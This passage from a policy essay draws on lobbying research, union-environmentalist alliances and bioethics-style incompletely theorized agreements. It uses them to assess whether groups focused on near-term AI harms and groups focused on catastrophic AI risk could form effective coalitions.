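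The values behind Dodyk's diagrams show the size of this loss. A version starts with a 25% chance of being good, which rises to 60% after a favourable finding and falls to 10% after an unfavourable one, so a single investigation produces a favourable finding 30% of the time. If the groups lobby separately, at least one version earns a favourable finding 51% of the time, and the version adopted then has a 60% chance of being good. If they form a coalition of this kind, their shared version succeeds 45% of the time, but then has only a 51% chance of being good. The policymaker knows the coalition may be hiding something but accepts the proposal because the alternative is worse.

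This kind of collusion requires moderate disagreement. Groups that want nearly the same thing do better by making separate attempts, since each would be happy enough with the other's version. If their goals are very far apart, no compromise is attractive enough for both to pay for research. The signalling argument also favours moderately different allies, but in that argument the policymaker gains from the alliance, whereas in Dodyk's model the policymaker can lose.

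Nobody has tested the model against real coalitions, and it assumes that groups don't care whether their policy works, which is unfair to most advocates. Still, it is easy to imagine a near-term harm group's lawyers concluding that an incident-reporting clause is unenforceable but keeping quiet because the group's partners have already announced joint support. A careful legislator could ask each partner for its own analysis of the bill.

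### What the studies of lobbying found

Early research gave little sign that groups in coalitions win more often than groups on their own. Dwidar's *Power to the Partner* lists four studies published between 1993 and 2006 that found either no connection between coalition work and policy outcomes or a negative one. One of them is a 2004 paper by Christine Mahoney and Frank Baumgartner.

Researchers got better results when they asked which coalitions win. According to Dodyk's review, Mahoney and Baumgartner found in 2015 that coalitions involving government officials were likely to succeed in Congress. In a 2012 study of federal agencies, David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found that coalitions influenced regulations if their members showed consensus and some of them could supply technical information. A coalition whose members submit contradictory comments would fail the first condition, however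 impressive its list of supporters.

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) is the study closest to the signalling argument. It covers 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and tests whether coalitions that combined different types of interest, such as business associations and non-governmental organisations, were more likely to get the policies they wanted. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success on issues that were salient among lobbyists, but less success on issues with low salience.

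Junk gives two explanations for the difference. Policymakers worry more about a backlash against a one-sided decision when many organisations are watching, and pressure from rival lobbyists gives the members of a diverse coalition a reason to settle their differences and get to work. On an issue that draws little attention, the members may struggle to work together and gain little from it.

Lorenz used interest groups' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014 to study which bills committees took up for amendment or sent on to the full chamber. LegBranch reports that Lorenz found a wide range of interests among a bill's supporters substantially improved its chances. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, all else equal, and supporters' campaign contributions had no detectable effect. Range mattered more under divided government, when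 a bill needs approval from more kinds of people.

The 2017 tax cuts show why Lorenz separates the range of interests in a coalition from its size. More organisations opposed the bill than supported it, but the opponents represented fewer kinds of interest, and the bill passed. The Republican bill to replace Barack Obama's health care law had much more varied opponents than supporters, and it failed. Two bills can't prove much, though, and a bill that gets a committee's attention is still far from becoming law.

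Coalitions also lobby federal agencies, which write the detailed rules that put laws into effect. Before a rule becomes final, the agency has to publish a draft and consider public comments. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but not those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger, richer or working on policies that got little attention.

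Dwidar's finding on salience is the opposite of Junk's, but both may be right. Junk measured attention from lobbyists and studied government decisions in five European countries, while Dwidar studied American civil servants, who probably have more freedom to follow good advice when no politician is interested. Lorenz's small coalitions and Dwidar's large ones are also hard to compare, because a committee chair needs votes later, whereas an agency mostly needs usable text.

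*Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examines how groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor can win something for members who are disadvantaged in more than one way. Organisational diversity and money made this advocacy more influential, but working in a coalition did not by itself.

Dwidar's book extends the evidence to about 2,000 coalitions and 2,400 rules issued by 150 agencies between 2000 and 2016. Dwidar counted organisations as a coalition if they signed a comment together, and used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the comment's wording reappeared in the final rule. Dwidar concludes that the ability to mobilise many different interests most distinguished the successful coalitions.

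Shared wording is a clever but imperfect measure of a coalition's influence. A coalition that persuades an agency to drop a clause leaves no text behind, and an agency may use a phrase that it would have chosen anyway. The book's opening examples are also all victories. In one of them, environmental justice groups joined oil industry associations in 2018 to oppose a change to the rules on selling petrol with 15% ethanol. Similar coalitions that lost matter just as much for estimating the odds.

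None of these studies shows how much work the members did. Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, tried to measure this by interviewing people from 168 of the 171 most active American health lobbies and from 74 coalitions. The average group belonged to about six of these coalitions but was a recognised leader in only one or two. Roughly a quarter of a typical coalition's members were leaders.

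Member groups were more likely to lead in coalitions that crossed party lines. Heaney and Leifeld asked 95 congressional staff members which groups they dealt with regularly and found reliable, then scored each group by how many more Republicans than Democrats named it. Scores ranged from −16 to +17. They measured a coalition's partisan diversity by the standard deviation of its members' scores, which ranged from about 1.3 to 9.8. Each extra point of diversity was associated with about 30% higher odds that a given member was a leader. For a member with a 25% chance of leading, that corresponds to a new chance of about 30%.

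This is evidence of effort and doesn't directly show whether the coalitions won. It also relies on one person's account of each coalition, and a lone Republican among Democrats may be easier to remember. But it suggests that groups saw bipartisan coalitions as worth their time. Heaney and Leifeld expected a weaker bias towards bipartisan coalitions at agencies insulated from elections, which fits Dwidar's finding that agencies didn't favour them.

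Case studies better show what the partners do for each other. *Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney 2017) follows advocates for the poor in the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform. They had few resources, so they worked with very different partners, chose them issue by issue, and used the coalitions to pool resources and pass information to policymakers. Phinney draws on press reports, including one about abortion opponents who worried about welfare cutoffs and another about Senate moderates defeating a "family cap", a rule denying extra aid for children born to mothers already on welfare. Yet the welfare law President Clinton signed in 1996 was still very restrictive. Allies with little in common may be able to remove a clause they all hate and still lose the larger fight.

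### Which fights coalitions choose

All the statistical studies above compare coalitions that groups chose to form. In *Teaming up with strangers*, Junk and Aizenberg describe earlier research on the decision to join as "a series of correlational studies", and the research on success has the same weakness. Groups may form coalitions on bills that were going to pass anyway, or when they are desperate, since strong opponents make allies more valuable.

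Comparing win rates can be misleading if coalitions form mostly on hard bills or mostly on easy ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 easy bills pass half the time, 100 hard ones pass a tenth of the time, and a coalition always adds five percentage points. If coalitions form on 80 of the hard bills and 20 of the easy ones, they win 23% of their fights while groups working alone win 42%, so coalitions look useless. If they form on 80 easy bills and 20 hard ones, they win 47% while groups working alone win 18%, so coalitions look very effective. The real benefit is five points in both cases. The early studies that found no effect could therefore have missed a real one, and the later studies could have exaggerated it.

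*Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows*, a study of 72 policies that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, found that coalitions of business and non-business groups usually arose on issues that the public and the media cared about. Those issues differ from obscure ones in many other ways, so a researcher who compares mixed coalitions with uniform ones is also partly comparing prominent issues with obscure ones.

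A harmless bill attracts a wide range of supporters because it threatens nobody. If it passes, the data would seem to show that the diversity of its supporters helped, even if it passed because it was harmless. Researchers can control for a bill's subject, sponsor and opponents, but they can't easily control for how harmless people in the legislature already thought it was.

A related problem is that the studies count a coalition as a winner even if it first watered down its demand until all the members could accept it. They can show that the coalition got what it asked for, but a partner also needs to know how much the coalition gave up before asking.

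### What joining costs

The most obvious drawback of an alliance is that its members must make concessions, because a bill that suits two groups is rarely the bill that either would have written. An alliance also takes time, because somebody has to attend the meetings. Going by Heaney and Leifeld's figures, only a minority of the members will probably do so.

A group also loses some freedom to take its own positions. Dwidar points out that advocacy groups depend on money from patrons and paying members, whose preferences they have to respect. To keep that support, groups need victories and a reputation of their own. A group that only signs a letter alongside many others may struggle to show a foundation what it achieved.

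Partners' reputations can also suffer because each has to answer for the others' statements. Heaney and Leifeld note that a diverse coalition can send a *negative* signal if people in power dislike seeing its members together. Catastrophic risk groups that make the polarisation argument expect Republican leaders to react this way.

A group can easily calculate the effect of concessions if it is willing to guess at some numbers. Suppose a partner values its preferred bill at 100 and gives it a 20% chance of passing without an alliance, for an expected value of 20. If concessions reduce the bill's value to 70, its chance of passing must rise to 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%, for the partner to break even. If the alliance also takes up staff time and annoys donors, and the partner counts this as a loss of 3 points, the chance must rise to about 33%.

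The starting chance matters a lot:

| Chance of passing without the alliance | Chance needed if the bill keeps 90% of its value | Chance needed if it keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 20% | 22% | 29% |
| 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 75% | 83% | Cannot break even |

Large concessions make sense when a bill is unlikely to pass, because raising its chances by a couple of percentage points is enough to justify them. A group whose bill is already likely to pass should concede very little. So two partners who disagree about a bill's chances will also disagree about how much to concede, even if they want the same law.

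Each partner has to estimate for itself whether the alliance is worth joining. The catastrophic risk group with the incident-reporting bill would lose almost nothing by letting the agency define incidents and publish summaries. If the bill kept 95% of its value to the group after those concessions, the alliance would only need to raise the bill's chance of passing from 20% to just over 21%.

The near-term harm group has a harder problem because, as the distraction argument holds, helping may take time away from its own bill. If it values its bill on automated hiring at 100, and working on the joint campaign would cut that bill's chance of passing from 20% to 15%, its expected loss would be 5. If incident reporting is worth only 30 to the group, its help would have to raise the reporting bill's chance of passing by about 17 percentage points to make up for that loss. A promise of help with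 the hiring bill could change the result if the group believed it.

None of the studies gives a figure that campaigners could use in this calculation. Heaney and Leifeld's 30% concerns who does the work inside a coalition, and the studies of success can't separate the effect of an alliance from the kinds of fight that attract one. Campaigners can better use the calculation to find out what the partners would have to believe, and then ask people who count votes whether it's plausible. Going from a 20% to a 29% chance of passage, for example, means raising the odds by about 60%.

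### From business alliances to two sets of advocates

The research mostly concerns alliances that any legislator would recognise as unusual. The signal Junk describes comes from agreement between different socio-economic interests, typically business associations and non-governmental organisations. By that standard, an alliance between the AI Now Institute and the Center for AI Safety would hardly count as diverse, since both are nonprofits that want more regulation of the same companies. It might score higher on Lorenz's measure, which counts social causes as well as industries.

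The signalling calculation supports the same conclusion. A near-term harm group does not usually oppose regulation, so it might endorse, say, 70% of good bills on frontier models and 35% of bad ones. If it joined the consumer group from the earlier example, it would raise the legislator's estimate from 0.50 to about 0.67, compared with 0.86 when the business association joined.

The camps' public quarrel could make the endorsement more valuable. Someone who has spent years calling extinction a distraction, and then supports a law written to prevent it, presumably sees something worthwhile in the law. But the endorsement gains this value only if the legislator knows about the quarrel. A staff member who doesn't will see two groups that worry about AI, and may treat the second as a like-minded ally that adds little.

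Near-term harm groups include more than research institutes, though, and some of the others would send a stronger signal. A teachers' union or a conservative family organisation has members in many districts and does not regularly support bills about dangerous models. A catastrophic risk group that wants a signal and has time to recruit only one partner may do better with one of these, or with an insurer, than with the academics it has been arguing with since 2023.

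The value of a mixed coalition also depends on the type of decision. Junk found that diversity helps when many lobbyists are involved, as they are on a major AI bill. A technical amendment that nobody else is following may be easier to win alone. At an agency, Dwidar's results favour a mixed coalition even on an obscure rule, and a joint comment on a draft rule costs far less than a campaign for a new law.

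Apart from any signal their alliance sends, advocates can help each other by sharing staff and expertise. Dwidar cites research from 2007 which found that only 25% of American social and economic justice organisations employed lobbyists and fewer than 30% had legal staff, compared with 54% and 50% of mainstream interest groups. Groups working on near-term AI harms, if they resemble these organisations, could use a partner's lawyers and lobbyists and offer their experience of auditing real systems in return. Such partners would first have to get to know each other, a problem that unions and environmental groups have had longer to work on.

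## Building ties between unlike memberships: unions and environmental groups

*They Reach an Audience We Do Not* (Gibson, 2014) found that national unions and environmental organisations in the United States cooperated more often than they competed between 1970 and 1985, although Americans tend to think of them as enemies, one defending jobs and the other forests. Since then, some of their alliances have lasted for decades, while a famous one was in serious trouble within eighteen months.

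### How unexpected partnerships form

Heersink and Lacombe, in *Power in a Union* (2023), ask how organisations with no earlier ties come to work together for years, rather than for a single bill. They call such a partnership unexpected if the groups aren't both close to the same political party and their members think the groups are incompatible. An unexpected partnership becomes possible when the groups face threats from the same adversary and each is too weak to deal with it alone. Weakness matters because few groups will accept the drawbacks of a partnership if they expect to win by themselves.

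Leaders on both sides then have to use this opportunity. In Heersink and Lacombe's cases, they encouraged members to see themselves as one group with a common enemy and linked the two causes to shared convictions about fairness and oppression. They also built institutions that kept people in contact, such as joint organisations and social events.

The American case began in 1973, when the Teamsters local for beer truck drivers around San Francisco went on strike against Coors and its distributors. The strike and the boycott of Coors beer that followed both went badly. Allan Baird, who directed the boycott, lived in the Castro, the centre of the city's gay life. He asked for help from Harvey Milk, a local shop owner and gay activist who hoped to win public office.

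Milk's movement badly needed allies, but organized labor was an awkward one. The Teamsters had a reactionary image, and the AFL-CIO had refused to endorse the Democratic candidate for president in 1972, partly because some of its leaders objected to the party's gay supporters.

Coors made the leaders' job easier by giving job applicants a lie detector test that asked whether they were pro-union and whether they were homosexual. Answering yes to either question ended the application. Milk and Howard Wallace, a gay activist and union member whom Baird recruited in 1974, used the test to argue that both groups were victims of the same employer. Milk also sent openly gay men to apply for union driving jobs, and Wallace was the first to get one. In 1975 Wallace co-founded Bay Area Gay Liberation, whose members took leaflets round the bars after meetings. More than a hundred bars in the area stopped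 selling Coors.

The Teamsters formally dropped out that same year because their regional leaders disagreed about the alliance. The boycott continued without them for about twelve more years, and Coors's share of the California market fell from a high of 40% to 14%. When the company added "sexual preference" to its non-discrimination policy in 1978, Wallace replied that the promise had "no teeth" unless workers had a union to enforce it. By then the unions were supporting gay rights in return. They signed contracts that protected gay workers, endorsed Milk's campaigns for the city's Board of Supervisors, and opposed a ballot measure to fire gay teachers.

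Heersink and Lacombe's other case is an alliance between gay activists and striking British miners in 1984 and 1985. They chose both cases because a partnership formed, and they warn against generalising from them. Many weak groups share an enemy and never speak to each other, so the theory is a better guide to what a partnership needs than to how often one will form. The union and environmental alliances help test the theory because some of them broke up.

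### One law for workers and neighbours

In the early 1980s, a factory worker in New Jersey could handle a chemical for years and know only its trade name or code number. In October 1982, at the New Jersey Senate Energy and Environment Committee's *Public Hearing on Worker and Community Right to Know Act* (1982), Bill Kane of the United Auto Workers released an unidentified gas into the room. When the chairman asked what it was, Kane told him not to worry, since "we have been using this for years, and nobody has died yet." He explained that this was what it was like to be told by a boss to use some "X-17 stuff".

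People outside the factories had the same problem. Firefighters testified that they went into burning plants without knowing what was on fire. A priest from Camden, a poor city where the county planned to burn sewage sludge, wanted to know what local factories were putting into the sludge. Workers could also carry asbestos home. The president of a union local at the Thiokol chemical plant said most people there went home in the clothes they had worn around it. The Sierra Club and the League of Conservation Voters supported the bill alongside the state AFL-CIO and the chemical workers.

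The New Jersey Legislature's *Worker and Community Right To Know Act* (1983) dealt with all of them through one system of disclosure. Employers had to list the hazardous substances at their workplaces and send the lists to state and county health officials and to the local fire and police departments. Some also had to report how much of each they stored and how much they released into the air and water. Workers got labeled containers and fact sheets that described health effects in non-technical language. In the act's opening findings, legislators wrote that people had a right to know the risks they faced so that they could make decisions about "their employment and their living conditions".

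Asking for information made the alliance much easier to hold together than asking for a ban would have. Workers gained by learning what they handled, and the neighbours' part of the law didn't require anyone in the coalition to give up a job. Industry warned that manufacturers would leave the state, but Jeffrey (1990), in *HELP in New Jersey*, reports that this attempt to divide the coalition failed and that the threatened exodus did not happen. Jeffrey was active in the coalition, so this is a participant's account.

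Geography helped too. Mayer's *Blue-green coalitions* (2009) points to New Jersey's dense population and the closeness of its homes to its factories.

The partners also already knew each other. An organisation of Philadelphia union and health activists had been pushing for a federal right to know since 1976. *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* (2025), a history of the movement, describes how these activists and others set up the Delaware Valley Toxics Coalition in 1979. It soon had more than forty member organisations, including environmental groups and working-class neighbourhood associations. In January 1981 it won the first city ordinance in the country to give both workers and the public a right to this information, and its organisers then helped to build the coalition in New Jersey. Kane had apparently already tried his gas trick on Philadelphia's city council in 1980.

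After the coalition's success in New Jersey, its leaders revived it in 1987 to campaign for a right to inspect dangerous plants. One co-chair came from an environmental federation and one from a chemical workers' local. More than 140 organisations had joined by 1990.

Two years later, a bill in the legislature could have split its members. According to a factsheet from the New Jersey Right-to-Know and Act Coalition (1992), the bill would have given farmworkers the right to know for the first time while "gutting protection for all other workers and the environment". The farmworkers' own support committee opposed it and backed a different bill. The New Jersey Work Environment Council, a related body dating from the 1980s, was still bringing unions and environmentalists together when Mayer wrote about it in 2009.

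The law itself was harder to preserve. By August 1983 ten states had right-to-know laws, and chemical companies disliked having to follow different rules in each. In November the Reagan administration issued a national workplace standard, partly to preempt (override) as many state and local requirements as it could. New Jersey's *Right to Know* page now describes the state act's workplace benefits mainly in terms of public employees, probably because the national standard covers private ones. Private-sector unions therefore got much of what they wanted from a federal rule that they hadn't written and that some of them had called too weak in earlier drafts.

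### What brokers did in Massachusetts

Brokers are people or organisations trusted on both sides who carry information and proposals between them. In *School custodians and green cleaners*, Senier, Mayer and colleagues (2007) studied how brokers worked in a coalition that got Boston's public schools to switch to safer cleaning products. The brokers brought together union members, health advocates, community groups and school administrators to discuss what each wanted for itself as well as what they had in common, so custodians and environmental campaigners didn't have to pretend to have the same priorities.

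The coalition argued from the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act on good evidence of harm without waiting for conclusive proof. The union could read the principle as a demand for safer work, and the environmentalists could read it as a demand for fewer toxic chemicals. Both readings led to the same change in what the schools bought.

Mayer's *Cross-Movement coalition formation* (2009) uses interviews and observation to study a larger group, the Alliance for a Healthy Tomorrow, which formed in Boston in 2001. According to the University of Florida's *Health concerns unite unions, environmentalists, UF author says* (2009), the alliance campaigned for a state law requiring companies to prove a product safe before selling it. Mayer found leaders and brokers trying to build an identity that workers and environmentalists could share, much as Milk and Wallace had done. Mayer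 also links the unions' interest in new allies to their decline from about 36% of the American workforce in 1945 to 12%, which fits Heersink and Lacombe's point about weakness.

Brokers who have worked in both movements can explain each side's habits to the other before misunderstandings become grievances. *Blue-Green Coalitions* (Gould, Lewis and Roberts, 2004) draws on research by Fred Rose, who found that unions tend to be hierarchical and focused on results, while environmental groups prefer consensus and care about how they reach it. A union officer might leave an environmental meeting convinced that nothing had happened, while the environmentalists might decide that the officer was a bully.

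Both Massachusetts studies follow coalitions that formed, so neither can show what would have happened without brokers. They are better evidence of what brokers do than of how much difference brokers make.

### Seattle, 1999

In November 1999, unions and environmentalists protested in Seattle against a meeting of the World Trade Organization, which oversees the rules of international trade. In the best-known story from that week, a Sierra Club member dressed as a sea turtle calls out "Turtles love Teamsters", and a truck driver answers that Teamsters love turtles. People began to talk about a "Seattle coalition".

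Gould and colleagues found very little cooperation behind the phrase. Union speakers concentrated on wages, lost jobs and sweatshops, while the environmental groups talked mostly about logging, endangered species and genetically modified organisms. The two sides had little direct contact before or during the protests, and a third organisation, the Direct Action Network, handled what coordination there was. Their members mainly met when the police attacked the marches and people turned to each other for protection.

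Within eighteen months, unions and environmental groups were fighting over energy. Vice-President Dick Cheney invited union leaders to the White House and asked them to support drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge and building thousands of power plants. The administration also wanted help resisting tighter fuel-efficiency standards and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Unions lobbied on the administration's side on all four issues, and the environmental groups lost badly, though the refuge stayed closed to drilling for the time being.

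The Seattle coalition had the shared adversary that Heersink and Lacombe's theory requires, but the big organisations had done little to connect their members. They had also picked the easiest kind of joint action: like the senators who voted down the moratorium on state AI laws, they could oppose the same thing without agreeing on what should replace it. When Cheney then asked the unions about specific projects that would employ their members, the unions had made no promises to the environmental groups that might have made them hesitate.

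### The BlueGreen Alliance and Keystone XL

The most ambitious attempt to do better began in 2006, when Leo Gerard, president of the United Steelworkers, and Carl Pope, executive director of the Sierra Club, founded the BlueGreen Alliance. They argued that environmental policy could create manufacturing and construction jobs, and that these should be union jobs. Gerard pointed to the new bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, for which California bought Chinese steel. The purchase took business from American steelworkers, and Gerard argued that making steel in China also caused far more pollution than making it in the United States.

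The Alliance is a standing organisation with its own staff, and by early 2012 it had grown to include nine of the AFL-CIO's member unions. One member was the Laborers' International Union of North America, which represents construction workers. The Laborers had supported tighter limits on carbon emissions than the Obama administration or other unions did, and they trained workers to insulate buildings.

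Construction unions wanted to build Keystone XL, a 1,700-mile pipeline that would carry oil from the tar sands of Alberta to refineries in Texas. Four unions had signed project labor agreements with the pipeline company, TransCanada, setting the terms for union work. Sweeney (2016) argues in *Contested Futures* that construction unions expected similar agreements on many later projects if this one went ahead. The Laborers' union put unemployment among construction workers at 16%.

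Other unions saw no reason to support the pipeline. The two main transit unions came out against it in August 2011, and nurses' unions joined them later. In January 2012 President Obama put off a decision. The Steelworkers and the unions representing service, communications and auto workers backed the delay, but Sweeney distinguishes this from opposing the pipeline itself. The Laborers were angry nonetheless and left the BlueGreen Alliance on 20 January. Their president, Terry O'Sullivan, said they were "repulsed by some of our supposed brothers and sisters" for lining up with "job killers like the Sierra Club".

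It is unclear whether the Alliance itself had opposed the pipeline. The Nation's *Actually, the Labor-Green Alliance Has Never Been Stronger* (2016) states that it had and that the Laborers left for this reason. But in its exit statement, the union blamed "some of the alliance's labor and environmentalist members" (LIUNA, 2012), and O'Sullivan praised the Alliance's director and staff for "historic and groundbreaking work".

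Neither source cites a position the Alliance took in its own name. The union's version is more believable, since people angry enough to call their old partners job killers would probably have criticized the Alliance too if it had opposed Keystone. The Alliance's current director also says it works by consensus, and it could hardly have reached a consensus against Keystone with the Laborers as members. But that description dates from 2026, and only a statement by the Alliance from 2011 or 2012 could settle the matter.

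The Alliance may have stayed neutral, but it still lost a member. The Laborers would not stay in an organisation with groups campaigning against their jobs, whatever its official position. Rules about what members may do on their own can address part of this problem, but no rule would have made the pipeline matter less to people who were out of work. Obama finally rejected the pipeline in November 2015.

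The rest of the Alliance survived. *BlueGreen Alliance celebrates 20 years and tackles Trump impact* (People's World, 2026) lists among the Alliance's members the Steelworkers, the service, communications and auto workers' unions, and three construction unions (the Plumbers, Painters and Bricklayers).

Its best years came under President Biden. The director, Jason Walsh, told the left-wing paper that the Alliance helped persuade Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia to stop blocking Biden's main climate and energy bill. It did this by talking about jobs and economic development in a state whose coal industry was dying. Manchin also got concessions, and many other people were lobbying him, so Walsh's account can't show how much the Alliance contributed. Still, the Alliance had something to offer a coal-state senator that an environmental group alone would have lacked.

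Much of that has since been reversed. Congress removed tax credits for wind power, and the Trump administration cancelled permits for wind farms. The Alliance has shifted much of its work to sixteen states. In Oregon it supported a 2024 law that set labour standards for offshore wind projects, but those projects also depend on federal leases and permits. In its twenty years, the Alliance has survived a serious dispute but lost one large member over it, and governments have adopted its measures and then reversed some of them.

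### Why some alliances lasted

There are few cases, and researchers have mostly written about the successes. Gould and colleagues complain of the same gap in the record of local coalitions. Still, four explanations come up repeatedly, though each fits at least one case poorly.

The Laborers' exit is the clearest example of how concentrated job losses can split a coalition. Everyone benefits from a more stable climate, but cancelling a pipeline takes work away from the particular people who were counting on it. The unions that opposed Keystone had no members who would have worked on it, as the Laborers pointed out with some bitterness. New Jersey's disclosure law and Boston's safer cleaning products did not threaten anyone's job as directly.

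Concentrated job losses don't always divide unions from environmental groups. Few industries concentrate job losses more than coal, yet Gibson found the two sides cooperating in the mid-1970s on national coal rules meant to protect both miners and the air. Those rules could include something for the miners, whereas Keystone was a yes-or-no decision about one project. Concentrated losses seem to damage coalitions most when the demand can't be changed to compensate the workers. They can also push a union towards environmentalists. In 2026 the head of the building trades unions attacked Trump for shutting down offshore wind projects because the projects would have employed their members.

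Gould and colleagues argue that unions have a better record of supporting environmental causes than environmentalists have of supporting unions. They think environmental groups that kept quiet about plant closures can't reasonably expect unions to help protect wilderness. The strongest example of environmentalists supporting a union is the 1973 strike against Shell by the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers over health and safety. Eleven environmental groups promoted the union's boycott of Shell, which *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* calls a breakthrough in relations between the two movements. The strikers won a joint safety committee and access to the company's records on illness and death.

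But the Laborers had campaigned for climate legislation, and by O'Sullivan's own account the Alliance had done valuable work for green jobs. This mutual help didn't outweigh the pipeline. Past favours may persuade a partner to tolerate a disagreement whose consequences it can bear, but they probably can't persuade it to accept losing what its members most want.

Rose thought local alliances were more promising than national ones, because people can help their neighbours in a strike or a pollution fight. Brian Obach, another sociologist, favoured national alliances, because union and environmental group staff in Washington live similar lives, meet socially and can take a longer view than members who fear for their jobs.

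Both Rose's and Obach's views have evidence against them. The BlueGreen Alliance has lasted for twenty years at the national level, which counts against Rose's view. Gould and colleagues also quote messages from a local Sierra Club email list whose writers worried that taking up social causes would drive supporters away. New Jersey counts against Obach's view, as does a protest at a refinery in Richmond, California. The Nation's *Unions and Environmentalists* reports that an organiser there kept hearing from union members about their children's asthma. Sweeney notes that many local construction unions kept working with others on renewable energy and energy efficiency even at the height of the Keystone dispute. In the successful local cases, the union's members lived with the pollution themselves, a condition that can vary from town to town.

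Prior ties make an alliance quicker to start and help it get through misunderstandings, but alliances can form without them. The contrast between New Jersey, where leaders had worked together for years before the bill, and Seattle, where the organisations had barely met, suggests that ties matter. In the Coors case, however, Baird and Milk's communities had almost no earlier connection, and they still built an alliance that changed union contracts and outlasted the strike, partly because Wallace belonged to both. Ties also don't guarantee that an alliance will last. The Laborers had plenty of ties to the people they walked out on, but the Keystone dispute wasn't a misunderstanding that those ties could help resolve.

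Of the four factors, concentrated losses best predict whether an alliance will break, provided one also considers whether the alliance can change its demand to compensate the losers. The other three have more to do with how an alliance starts and how much strain it can take.

### The same questions for the two AI camps

An alliance between near-term harm groups and catastrophic risk groups would have a less reliable common adversary than Coors was. Both camps oppose the investors who want to override state AI laws, but some catastrophic risk groups are friendlier to Anthropic. A near-term harm group that sees every large AI company as part of the problem may end up on the opposite side from its partner once Anthropic endorses a bill.

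Mutual weakness looks more promising as a basis for a coalition, since each camp lacks something the other has. But it depends on whether each camp believes it needs the other. A group that expects its donors or its friends in Congress to get a law passed has little reason to share the drafting of it.

Jobs are less of an obstacle between the two camps' research and advocacy organisations. Nobody at the AI Now Institute would lose their job if developers had to report dangerous incidents. The problem would return if the alliance took in construction unions, which want the work that data centres bring. Advocates can also suffer other concentrated losses. Gould and colleagues point out that many donors to the big environmental groups owned shares in companies that were cutting jobs, so supporting the workers put the groups' income at risk. Similarly, a catastrophic risk group could lose its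 Republican contacts, and a near-term harm group could lose members who think it has joined the industry's side.

Partners could learn a good deal about each other before they draft anything. The environmental groups that backed the Shell strike did not directly gain a new park or clean air rule from it. A catastrophic risk group could similarly spend money and lobbyists' time on, say, tenants' right to learn why a screening system rejected them. A near-term harm group that distrusts talk of extinction would then have some evidence of its partner's intentions besides the partner's word.

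They would also need brokers, since few researchers have worked closely with people in the other field. Researchers who publish in both fields are obvious candidates, but publishing may not be enough. Gay activists and truck drivers listened to Wallace because he had handed out leaflets with the activists and had driven a beer truck himself.

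## Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons: bioethics commissions

Partners who know each other still have to agree on a text. Boston's custodians and environmentalists reached an incompletely theorized agreement by using a principle that each side could interpret in its own way. Government commissions on medical ethics show how people reach such agreements. Their members often disagreed about the moral status of an embryo or a fetus but still had to recommend rules.

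### Sunstein, Rawls and the truce

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the idea in 1995 to explain how judges with different theories of justice can decide cases together. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some supporters believe people have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can all back the same law without settling whose reason is right.

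People can agree at one level of abstraction and disagree at another. They may share a broad principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone favours equality, for example, but people argue about affirmative action. They may agree on a mid-level rule, such as a ban on racial discrimination by the government, but disagree about both the theory behind it and how it applies to hard cases. Sunstein was most interested in agreement at the lowest level, on a particular outcome and a modest reason for it. For example, a court can rule that a company may not fire someone for doing jury service, and it need not decide what makes an employment contract fair.

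On this view, a deadlocked group should try discussing something more specific. That saves time, which judges and legislators are short of. It also makes losing easier to accept, because the losing side has lost only one decision and nobody has declared its deepest convictions false.

Sunstein didn't think these agreements were always good. People can agree on an unjust outcome, and if nobody has to give reasons, the injustice is harder to challenge. Decisions made one at a time can also contradict each other, and only someone with a wider theory is likely to notice. He thought people should usually avoid arguing about deeper principles, but that they sometimes need to.

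The philosopher John Rawls had a more ambitious idea, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of justice for their society, each finding support for them in their own doctrine. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because faith has to be voluntary, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Rawls looked for agreement on general principles, whereas Sunstein would have a divided group look for agreement on specifics.

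Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only while power is balanced. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, who might tolerate each other while neither side could win, but not once one side could. An agreement without shared reasons may be only a truce of this kind. A partner can't tell from the wording, so it has to ask what the other side would do with the clause if it no longer needed allies.

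### A proposal for the two AI camps

In 2021 two AI policy researchers, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed that people worried about AI's near-term effects and people worried about its long-term effects should cooperate through incompletely theorized agreements. They said this approach requires an underlying disagreement that looks intractable, at least for now, and a shared practical problem that is urgent. They thought AI policy met both conditions. The field was also young enough that positions had not yet hardened, and they expected this opportunity to pass.

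They suggested four subjects for such agreements: the publication of AI research that could be misused, military AI, disinformation, and the use of AI to manipulate people. On publication, some people fear new tools for criminals, and others fear the open development of very advanced systems. Activists and lawyers had already worked on military AI alongside the Future of Life Institute. Critics focused on near-term harms oppose manipulation because companies and governments already profit from it, while people focused on the long term worry that a regime could use it to make its values permanent.

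Stix and Maas acknowledged the weaknesses of this approach. An agreement that skips the reasons can be brittle, because nobody has worked out its limits, and the partners may discover them only when a new question breaks the agreement. It is also a stopgap, and two groups that rush to support one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both to a better one. Stix and Maas also admitted that in recommending this approach they were assuming AI was urgent enough to justify it, which others could dispute.

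Stix and Maas also warned that vague agreements create a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". Partners who agree only that developers should behave responsibly have given up arguing about principles and got no policy in return. Stix and Maas wanted agreements on measures as concrete as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

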